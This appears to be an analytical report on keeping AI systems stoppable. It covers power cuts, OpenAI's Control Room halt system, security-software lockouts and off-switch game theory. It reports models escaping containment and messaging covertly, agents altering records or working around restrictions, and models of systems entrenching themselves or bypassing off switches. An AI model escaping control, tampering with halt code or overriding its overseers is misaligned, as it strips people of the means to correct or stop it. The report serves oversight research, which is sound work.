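Legal obstacles to cutting a data centre's power matter most when the danger is serious but short of a national catastrophe. If the danger were smaller, nobody would ask for the power to be cut, and in a national catastrophe officials might ignore the obstacles. But a wrongful stop also matters most in these intermediate cases. Cutting the supply to a shared data centre would presumably switch off other tenants too, and some of them might be the hospitals that officials were trying to protect.

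If each of the six steps had a one-in-five chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all six would fail in only about one in 16,000 emergencies. The report explains that this calculation is unreliable because a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, tamper with the computers that carry the order, and send its operators false readings so that nobody thinks an order is needed. If one emergency in 50 involved a system able to defeat all six steps, the overall failure rate would be at least 2%, more than 300 times the rate for independent failures.

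Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) puts the legal obstacles first, but a faster court order would not stop the generators. The Brown report criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

The report covers only US authority, not international coordination or controls inside the model. It also assumes that the system cannot quickly move elsewhere, and accepts that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The power switch performs badly in the analysis even under this fairly favourable assumption.

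### An AI system in charge of the cooling

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and they have to slow down or shut off if that heat is not removed. Whoever controls a data centre's cooling can therefore stop its computers without touching the power supply. In 2018 Google handed that control to an AI system in several of its data centres.

The project began two years earlier with a system that only made recommendations. The operators learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators themselves asked whether the company could get the same savings without the manual work, a change that would replace them at the controls.

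Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks running in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and the system picks the combination that saves the most while staying within set safety limits. Several of Google's eight safety mechanisms act before an instruction reaches the cooling equipment:

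- The system estimates its own confidence in each possible action and discards those it is unsure of.
- It checks the chosen actions against a list of safety constraints written by the data-centre operators.
- A separate control system at the site checks the instructions again, against constraints of its own.

If the AI system still breaks a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and a gradual handover prevents sudden changes in the equipment. Operators can also leave AI control at any time. The site then returns to its previous conventional rules, so they do not have to run the pumps and chillers by hand. This avoids much of the problem of lost skill that Bainbridge described.

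The on-site check is the most valuable of these protections because it tests the cloud's instructions with software that did not produce them. It would protect less well against a false temperature reading if both systems used the same sensors.

Google reported that the system cut the energy needed for each unit of cooling by about 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. Google deliberately limited the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. One operator was amazed to see the system use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The decision was a good one, but operators who are surprised by what the system does may also have trouble recognising when it makes a mistake.

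A wider range could also make it harder for operators to turn off AI control. If the AI system manages the equipment so well that the owner installs fewer chillers, the conventional rules may no longer be able to keep the site cool. Operators could still turn the system off, but they would have good reason not to. Google has not reported such a case. It would be a clear example of entrenchment, and it could result from a sensible attempt to save money.

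Operators also have less time to react than they did in 2018, because the AI servers of 2025 and 2026 draw much more power per rack than ordinary servers did then. One megawatt of servers would warm the air in a 1,000-cubic-metre room by almost 1 °C a second if nothing else absorbed the heat. Metal, walls and chilled water absorb a lot of it, but an operator might still have only minutes to notice that the cooling has gone wrong. In such a room, the automatic return to a neutral state protects the servers better than the human override, which is mainly useful for slower problems, such as a system that wastes water or wears out the pumps.

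### OpenAI's central halt system

A developer can improve the third step of the ladder, shutting down the model, without help from a utility or a court. OpenAI had strong reasons to do so in 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Agents meant to be isolated had used an internal software service to leave one another messages. As with the Triton attack, the intrusion came to light around the time of a malfunction. The software service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and the company began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

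The second escape, on 20 September, was smaller. An agent in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). For most of that time, the company could monitor the agent but had no effective way to override it.

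By November OpenAI had a central system for stopping research jobs, which it calls Control Room. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model being trained, and can raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains. Stopping a job therefore does not depend on researchers remembering to build a stop function into their programs.

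OpenAI's *Control Room* states that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because the software temporarily stores a recent permission instead of requesting a new one each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

A large research job can do a lot in the 35 seconds that a stop needs to take full effect. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent acted once every five seconds, such a team would take 70,000 actions in that time. Even so, the stop is now the shortest part of the process. With the September timings, a working halt would have ended the run about 19 minutes after it went wrong, and nearly all of that time would have passed before the monitor detected the problem and a person responded.

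### Using models to test their own containment

OpenAI trains its most advanced models behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what each model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and the third barrier cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the barriers as one layer of protection, alongside monitoring, safeguards that block dangerous requests, and training the models to behave as intended.

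It makes sense to test barriers with strong models, because a barrier that stops a human expert may not stop a model that works faster and can try thousands of approaches. A hole found by a model is as useful as one found by a person, since engineers can reproduce the escape and fix the hole.

When testers find nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The barriers may be sound, or the testers may share a blind spot with the model that the barriers are meant to contain. A tester with goals of its own might also find a hole and not report it. A clean result is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried their best and reported honestly, but OpenAI says that, at the research stage, it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

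Engineers could check this by planting some holes and counting how many the models report. If the models report 18 out of 20, they are probably good at finding holes of that kind, although a model that could tell planted holes from real ones might report only the planted ones. Human testers and models from other companies would have different blind spots and, with luck, different motives. OpenAI brought in outsiders after the July break-in. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote their own reports.

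### What makes a stop independent

Facebook's out-of-band network should have been independent of the main network, but the two went down together. Control Room avoids that failure because jobs need its permission to keep running. If Control Room breaks down, loses its connection or is switched off, the software that runs the models refuses all requests from the jobs that Control Room covers until the service returns. A stop order therefore does not have to get through a damaged network.

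Backup power has the opposite effect, because it lets a site run for hours or days without the grid. The temporary storage in OpenAI's system similarly holds 35 seconds' worth of permission. In both cases, the size of the store determines how long the computers can keep running after people outside withhold power or permission.

Under this design, any failure of Control Room halts all of the company's frontier research. OpenAI can accept that because a paused training job harms nobody. Such a halt would be harder to accept in a hospital that used a model to help monitor patients. OpenAI handles its public services separately, through a more centralised set-up with its own means of taking models offline. Frequent false stops would also tempt staff to make the permission last longer or exempt important jobs, much as engineers at the Saudi refinery left their keys in the programming position.

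The weakest point is the code that grants permission. Control Room also refuses requests if it detects tampering with itself, but a subtle change that made it keep approving a stopped job could go unnoticed, because the expected signal would keep arriving. During research, the barriers should keep a model away from that code. Before a public release, however, employees use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's message channels, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in the risk. If the model can alter the halt system's code, the stop is no longer independent of the model.

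OpenAI could prevent this by requiring people to approve every change to the halt system's code, on machines that the models cannot use. This hardening would protect people's ability to override the models. It would slow urgent repairs, but the models stop when the halt system breaks, so the delay would mostly hold up research.

Control Room stops a model's new output, but a program the model has already launched could keep running on another computer, and so could a copy of the model on machines outside the system. To stop these, someone may have to go to the building and disconnect the equipment, including the batteries. A physical disconnect needs no software from the system it stops, but staff have to be able to reach it without logging in through that system, which Facebook's engineers could not count on in 2021.

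## Security software that decides who is an intruder

Many organisations now run software that watches logins, files and network traffic for signs of an attack. It can suspend a user's account or cut a computer off from the network without waiting for a person to approve. This can stop an intruder before the damage spreads, but it can also lock out an employee by mistake. That employee may be the engineer needed to fix the problem, who would then be in a similar position to Facebook's engineers in 2021, when they accidentally lost access to their own systems.

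### From advice to automatic lockouts

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts sort through alerts to find real attacks. Most alerts are not attacks, and sorting them is monotonous. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent they built while two of them worked as analysts in a university's centre. The agent looks up the background to an alert in logs and outside databases, then drafts a report for an analyst, who makes the decision. Its tools can only read data, so the agent cannot lock anyone out, though a bad investigation wastes time.

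Over four months of voluntary use, analysts reused the agent's findings in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, though that comparison relied on their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

Other products act by themselves. Microsoft says its Defender software can disable an account, block a suspicious device's communications or isolate a computer from the network. Before acting, it combines evidence from email, logins and devices, using several kinds of machine learning rather than a single general-purpose agent. Isolation has a time limit, and staff can reverse any automatic action.

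Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where an employee had opened a malicious file. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert, without any action by QNET's analysts. It took 102 seconds to decide and 26 seconds to act. An analyst would probably have needed longer just to understand the alert. But the 128 seconds are counted from the alert, and one part of Microsoft's timeline suggests that the employee may have opened the file up to 53 minutes earlier.

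AI agents have begun to do this work too, within limits. In July 2026 Blackpoint Cyber released for general sale an agent that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when it identifies them with high confidence, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) presents a research system that responded to an incident in about six seconds in trials. The system can take reversible containment measures once a second AI agent has checked the plan, but a human operator must approve anything irreversible. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that such systems depend on firm limits to their powers. Wider powers leave it unclear who authorises an action and when a person must step in.

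A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared ways of responding to an AI model's verdicts on 73 attack cases, with and without human review. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. In the automatic version, the software isolated anything it rated malicious with at least 80% confidence and closed every alert it rated benign. It contained only 17 attacks, but in a median of 8.9 minutes. Two of its 16 actions a day hit innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. When the threshold was raised to 95%, 1.3 of its 14 actions a day still hit innocent targets.

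The software contained fewer attacks because it dismissed real ones as benign. Human reviews fell from 76 a day to six, so nobody looked at most of the alerts it closed. A company could let software isolate computers quickly and still have people check what it dismissed, but these checks would mean the software saved them much less time.

### Why most of the people locked out can be innocent

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 logins are hostile, and that security software locks out 99% of the hostile ones and 1% of the legitimate ones. On average it locks out 9.9 intruders and 99.9 legitimate users, so about 91% of the people it locks out have done nothing wrong. Legitimate logins outnumber hostile ones by 999 to one, so even a 1% error rate among them causes most of the lockouts.

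The result depends heavily on how common attacks are and how often the software flags innocent people. The table assumes throughout that the software catches 99% of hostile logins.

| Hostile logins among 10,000 | Legitimate logins wrongly flagged | Intruders locked out | Legitimate users locked out | Legitimate share of lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 90 | 8% |
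| 10 | 0.001% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

Microsoft puts Defender's confidence for containment actions at 99% or higher. This figure measures precision, the share of the software's detections that are real attacks. If 10 out of 10,000 logins were hostile, 99% precision would require the software to wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 legitimate logins. Precision does not account for attacks the software misses. Microsoft itself decides which detections were correct, partly using machine-learning outputs, so customers cannot easily check the figure.

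Software can become this precise by requiring several signals to agree. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent, the 100 or so wrongful lockouts would fall to one. But the errors often share a cause. An engineer called in at 3 a.m. to deal with a breakdown may log in from an unusual place, on a borrowed laptop, and use rarely needed commands. The breakdown explains all three suspicious signals. Wrongful lockouts may therefore be most common in emergencies, when the organisation most needs the people it locks out.

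The software may be worth keeping on even if 91% of the people it locks out are innocent. If each of the 100 innocent people can restore access with a ten-minute phone call, correcting the mistakes takes about 17 hours in total, and a single intruder in a hospital's network could do far more harm. The case for keeping it on is weaker if one of them is a doctor who needs a patient's record immediately, or the only administrator who can lift the lockouts.

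An attacker might also cause lockouts deliberately. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that in certain conditions an attacker could use Defender's automatic response to disable every user account.

Owners can exempt accounts from automatic action, which gives them emergency access if the software goes wrong. Microsoft allows this but advises against it because exemptions can weaken the protection. An intruder who took over an exempt account would also be exempt. A reasonable compromise is to keep one or two exempt accounts that nobody uses day to day, with an alarm that goes off at every login.

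### The CrowdStrike failure

Security software can also shut people out without flagging anyone as an intruder. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a routine update for Windows computers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed 8.5 million of them, fewer than 1% of all Windows devices, Fortune (2024) reported. Emergency phone lines went down, hospitals delayed procedures, and airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights. Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage at billions of dollars.

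The update contained new rules for recognising attacks. These rules expected 21 pieces of information, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February, but nobody had noticed it because the earlier rules and tests accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value. When the software tried to read the missing item, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that an automatic check had passed the new rules because it also assumed there would be 21 items.

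The software's deep access made this small error much more damaging. Part of the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer instead of a single program. It also loaded early in start-up to catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs. An affected computer could therefore crash again each time it restarted, before anyone could repair it in the normal way.

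CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and checked for problems before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, although every hour of delay leaves computers open to a new kind of attack.

Disk encryption slowed the repairs. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, scrambles a disk so that a thief cannot read it. Microsoft released a repair tool that technicians could start from separate media, but on an encrypted computer they might first have to type in a recovery key. *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage* (Miller, 2024) reports that organisations that had not planned for this had to recover many machines by hand, which was expensive. If each repair took 15 minutes, a company with 10,000 crashed computers would need 2,500 hours of work, more than three weeks for 20 full-time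 technicians. A company that kept its recovery keys only on a crashed server would have to repair that server first.

By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software were online again.

### How a protective controller could become harder to overrule

CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something had gone wrong because their screens went blue, but a controller that mostly works well could become hard to overrule without anyone noticing. The argument has six steps.

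1. People tell a controller to prevent harm. Some human interventions cause harm, so the controller counts interventions as a risk.
2. It narrows people's access to reduce that risk.
3. People intervene less often, so fewer of the controller's own errors come to light.
4. People lose the skill to run the system themselves or to judge how well the controller runs it.
5. The organisation comes to depend on the controller, so stopping it costs more.
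6. The controller may also hold the logs by which people judge it.

The later steps can feed back into the earlier ones, as when lost skill becomes a reason to restrict people further.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar process, in which delegation and dependence gradually reduce people's influence without any hostility from the machine. The paper also points out that each step in this process needs its own evidence. People who delegate decisions have not necessarily lost control, because they may keep the power to decide and the means to replace the system.

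### Which steps have happened

A badly chosen score can make ordinary security software act as though human intervention were a risk, even though the software has no aims. Suppose staff release 100 locked accounts, 99 belonging to colleagues and one to an intruder. If engineers tune the software only to minimise break-ins, those releases count as one loss and no gain. Blocking every release would improve the score but leave 99 colleagues locked out. Engineers can fix this by also counting wrongful lockouts as losses. There is no well-known case of security software learning to block releases in this way, so this step is an inference.

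Security software already restricts people's access. According to Microsoft, Defender can predict where an attacker will move next and restrict accounts in advance, including those of the most powerful administrators. People chose to use the product and can undo what it does, which is a good reason not to describe such restrictions as a machine taking over. That reason is weaker if the people who set the permissions have a distorted picture of how much harm break-ins and wrongful lockouts do. Managers hear about a break-in, but seldom about an engineer who lost an hour to a wrongful lockout, so they will probably tighten permissions more often than they loosen them.

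The right to undo an action also matters less if the action has taken full effect before anyone understands it. For this reason, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) distinguish nominal authority from effective control in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure. They also warn that protective AI systems can amplify a disturbance when they react to one another. For example, if one system isolates a server, a second might treat the server's disappearance as an attack and isolate the machines around it. They found only 23 sources on how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence, and describe the evidence on such failures as sparse.

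A company that lets security software decide who is an intruder could lose evidence of the software's errors. In the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the researchers knew which cases were attacks, so they could count the ones the software failed to contain. A company using the same software would see faster containment and fewer alerts to review, and might conclude that security had improved. Lockouts are also hard to check afterwards, because if software isolates a computer and nothing bad follows, the software may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one.

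Outside auditors could break this loop by examining a random sample of the alerts that the software closed. In the simulation it apparently closed about 54 a day, so checking one in ten would add only five or six daily reviews. The sample needs to be random because auditors who used the software's confidence scores to choose alerts would tend to miss the mistakes it made with high confidence.

Security analysts may lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. The evidence on whether people also defer too readily to AI is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort. Participants with a favourable view of AI also made fewer corrections. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military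 Academy with the general public, found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. That experiment did not test whether people notice a problem that the AI system has failed to flag, as an analyst would have to after the software had dismissed an attack.

The 90% reuse rate at the university could mean that the agent was good or that analysts had stopped checking it carefully. Banstola and colleagues attribute it largely to reports that laid out the evidence so that analysts could easily verify it. The idea that analysts lose skill when they work with AI is still mostly inferred from other industries.

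Some organisations have also already come to depend on this software. QNET has a small security team and relies on Defender to handle the first five minutes of a serious incident. Without automatic response, QNET would have to hire more analysts or accept slower containment. Relying on Defender may be sensible for such a company, but it makes the software harder to stop, much as backup power makes a data centre harder to switch off.

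Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff using Defender review its automatic actions and release accounts through a page in the same product. Ordinary software has no motive to falsify this record, but the record may omit whatever the software failed to detect. The AI company Anthropic has published test cases in which AI agents took actions such as altering records or hiding a code change, but no AI security agent is known to have falsified its own record in real use. Owners can reduce the risk by copying every log entry to a separate computer where the software can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

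In ordinary use, people have already narrowed access and become dependent. Simulations and tests provide some evidence on lost errors and unreliable logs. Nobody has documented all six steps reinforcing one another in a single organisation.

### Entrenchment by design, by accident and on purpose

Security companies make their software hard to turn off, even for someone with an administrator's password, because an intruder who gains an administrator's powers will want to disable it first. In September 2024, two months after the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft met security vendors to discuss a new platform for their products. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) lists protection against tampering among the subjects they covered.

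People can also reverse entrenchment of this kind. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules in stages and gave customers more control over where and when they install them. It also hired two outside companies to review its code. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes changes that let vendors build security products that run outside the kernel, which should make recovery easier when one fails. CrowdStrike had warned in 2024 that robust security products would still need a kernel driver for at least some functions until much more work was done.

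These reforms are good evidence that control doesn't always drift in one direction. But they followed a failure that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in a single day. A hundred wrongful lockouts spread over a year put much less pressure on anyone to change the software.

Entrenchment can also be a by-product of optimisation, as with the 100 released accounts, where nobody wanted to strand 99 colleagues. Better scores and random audits help here because the software doesn't resist them. An organisation can also practise working without automatic response, perhaps for an hour a month on one part of its network. An attacker might strike during that hour, but the drill would show whether staff could still cope and restore some of the practice they had lost to the software.

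In the most serious case, an AI system would try to become harder to stop because staying in control helped it reach its goals. A detector that only scores logins cannot plan to do this, but a capable AI agent with wide access might. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this possibility as conditional. Continued operation and extra resources can be useful for many goals, but not every capable system will necessarily seek them.

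Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions during tests and internal use, with minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far. A model that gets around a restriction to finish a task is not necessarily trying to entrench itself. Anthropic also assessed more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions. The test cases with altered records are closer to the behavior predicted in the argument, because some of those agents pursued motives of their own against their users' instructions. The claim that an AI system would go on to entrench itself as a security controller is still an inference.

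Outside audits work less well against such a system, because the system might behave well during an inspection or give the auditors false records. Auditors would need evidence that the system had not handled, such as traffic records from separate network equipment. Somebody would also need an account that could shut the system down and that the system could not suspend. Both measures also help against ordinary faults.

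## A mathematical model of when a machine accepts being switched off

An AI system may have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it cannot finish most tasks once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine would leave its off switch alone. The machine has to be working for the person at the switch and unsure what that person wants, and the person has to decide reasonably well.

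### Act, switch off or ask

The game has one machine, one person and one proposed action. The machine can bypass the switch and take the action at once, or it can switch itself off. It can also tell the person what it plans and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the machine off.

Let U be what the action is worth to the person. U is negative if the action does harm, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the machine only has a probability for each value U might take. The machine's goal is to get the person as much value as it can.

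Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by those probabilities. The machine can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, so the best it can do without asking is max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two.

A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The outcome is always the larger of U and 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0.

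Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a machine that could not ask would switch itself off. Asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the action only when U is positive. Even a machine that was 99.9% sure of a good result would do better to ask, since a rational person would allow a good action and block a bad one. The advantage disappears only if the machine is completely certain.

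This works because the person's decision carries information about U. If lightning switched the machine off half the time, regardless of what the machine was about to do, waiting would be worth −1 (half of −2), so the machine would do better to switch itself off.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because it has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not.

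Let *e* be the chance that the person decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions then go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*. If the action has a 60% chance of being good, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%.

A more confident machine tolerates fewer mistakes. If it gives the good outcome a 95% probability, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it waits only if *e* is below about 9.5%.

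| Machine's probability of the good outcome | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Machine waits if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

The limit is highest, at 50%, when the machine assigns the good outcome a probability of two in three. Acting and switching off are then equally good, so any advice that is right more than half the time is worth having.

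A confident machine loses more from wrongful stops than from missed ones, because it expects few of its actions to be bad. When it is 95% confident, acting is worth 8.5. Waiting is worth 9.3 if the person wrongly stops 1% of good actions and misses 10% of bad ones, the rates used earlier for a single key holder, so the machine would wait. If the two rates were swapped, waiting would be worth only 8.54.

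*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general formula behind these sums. The formula does not require Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumptions that the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people err less when more is at stake. The paper treats a person who is right with probability *p* as a rational player who has the true preferences with probability *p* and the opposite ones otherwise. The machine then needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case.

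The assumption about stakes can matter a lot. In one version of the original model, a person who wrongly stopped 27% of the +10 actions would wrongly allow only 12% of the −20 ones. People probably take more care over big decisions, but that doesn't help much if a stuck gauge makes a disaster look normal.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a mistaken person does not want the worst outcome, and that the machine in the 2017 version never learns anyone's preferences. The first objection does not affect the calculations above, which need only an error rate. In their version, the machine learns from the person's choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. They too find that a machine has a reason to leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

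*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also considers people who cannot rank two options at all, and argues that a machine has to represent these gaps in their preferences explicitly instead of forcing every preference onto one scale.

### When the machine's confidence is mistaken

Suppose the machine estimates a 95% chance of the good outcome, but the true chance is 60%, and the person errs 15% of the time. By the machine's estimate, waiting is worth 7.9 on average and acting is worth 8.5, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 3.9. The machine is designed to serve the person and calculates correctly, but its wrong probability estimate leads it to bypass the override when the override would have helped.

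Underconfidence loses less than overconfidence here. If the true odds were 95 to 5 and the machine believed 60 to 40, it would wait and get 7.9 instead of 8.5, a loss of about 0.6 compared with 5.9 from overconfidence. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces the value it can produce, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

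Designers can also give the machine the wrong goal by accident. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models a machine with a 10% chance of a sign error in its code, which makes it count a loss of 50 as a gain. The error does damage in half of those cases, or 5% overall, for an average loss of 2.5. Since the most anyone can gain in the game is 2, the machine is not worth running. A stop button does not change this if the faulty machine can choose whether to obey, because the error leads it to conclude that the person is wrong.

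If the designers instead hard-code the machine to stop on command, the person can get an average of 0.9 from the same game. Stopping then depends on one small piece of code that engineers can check, rather than on the machine's entire model of human preferences. But the faulty machine may still find a route that avoids the point where the button works, and then the person again loses on average.

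Carey also tried giving the machine a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it expected from continuing. This worked when avoiding the button slightly reduced the machine's reward, but failed when avoiding it brought a tiny benefit, for example because the machine could use the button's parts for something else.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a reasonable case against always obeying. It proves that if people sometimes give bad orders, a machine with a correct model of their preferences does better by acting on those preferences than by following every order. In the paper's simulations, the machine obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

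But the machine's model will rarely be correct. Milli and colleagues found that a machine whose model leaves out something people care about disobeys too often, while one whose model includes irrelevant considerations obeys more. They advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right when acting wrongly does much more harm than asking unnecessarily, as in the example above.

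### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that the machine's best policy can be to bypass the switch, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In the paper's example, a machine helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

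| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the average of +3 and −5 is negative, so the person stops the machine. On version 2.0 the average of −1 and +5 is positive, so the person lets it run. This policy is worth 1 on average.

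They do better if the machine runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code. When the machine waits, the person then knows the code is new, allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. This is worth 7/4, and no other policy does as well.

If the machine told the person which code it has, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can report everything it has observed, always waiting is among the best policies. This is a strong argument for good displays and honest reports. Reporting helps less when the machine has millions of observations and the person has a minute to read them.

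Partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or letting the machine send slightly more detailed messages, can make the machine wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the best policy is for the machine to run one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person loses the chance to stop the machine in half the cases, including one where running the code does harm.

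In each of these games, bypassing the switch is better for the person by definition, because the payoffs measure the person's own interests. Garber and colleagues point out that real payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. Someone might accept a slightly lower average payoff in return for always making the final decision. Garber and colleagues also do not settle how often situations like these games arise outside constructed examples.

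### Delay, other people and other goals

In these models, asking doesn't reduce the payoff, but in practice it takes time. If waiting reduces the payoff by *d*, the machine that is 95% confident gets 9.5 − *d* from asking a perfect person, so it acts alone whenever *d* is above 1. Inagaki found the same trade-off for an engine failure just before take-off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 analysis by Freedman and Gleave, concludes that penalties for asking, repeated rounds or irrational people can each make a machine stop deferring. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when a machine should use limited human attention.

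U also measures the value to only one person, the switch holder. If an action is worth +10 to the switch holder and −20 to the neighbours, a perfectly rational switch holder allows it. Giving the neighbours a switch would protect them, but they could then block actions that merely annoy them but help many other people. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether a machine that defers when it is the only one still defers when several interact. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also extends the original game to multiple agents.

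A hostile person at the switch, who stops every good action and allows every bad one, has an error rate of 100%. At odds of 60 to 40, waiting for that person is worth 6 − 14 = −8. If one person in ten is hostile and the rest err 5% of the time, the average error rate is 14.5%. Suppose the machine cannot tell who is hostile. If it assigns a 60% probability to the good outcome, it still waits for everyone. If it assigns 95%, it bypasses everyone, including the nine honest people. Keeping hostile people away from the switch would make the more confident machine more likely to wait for everyone else, which is an argument for restricting access to the override.

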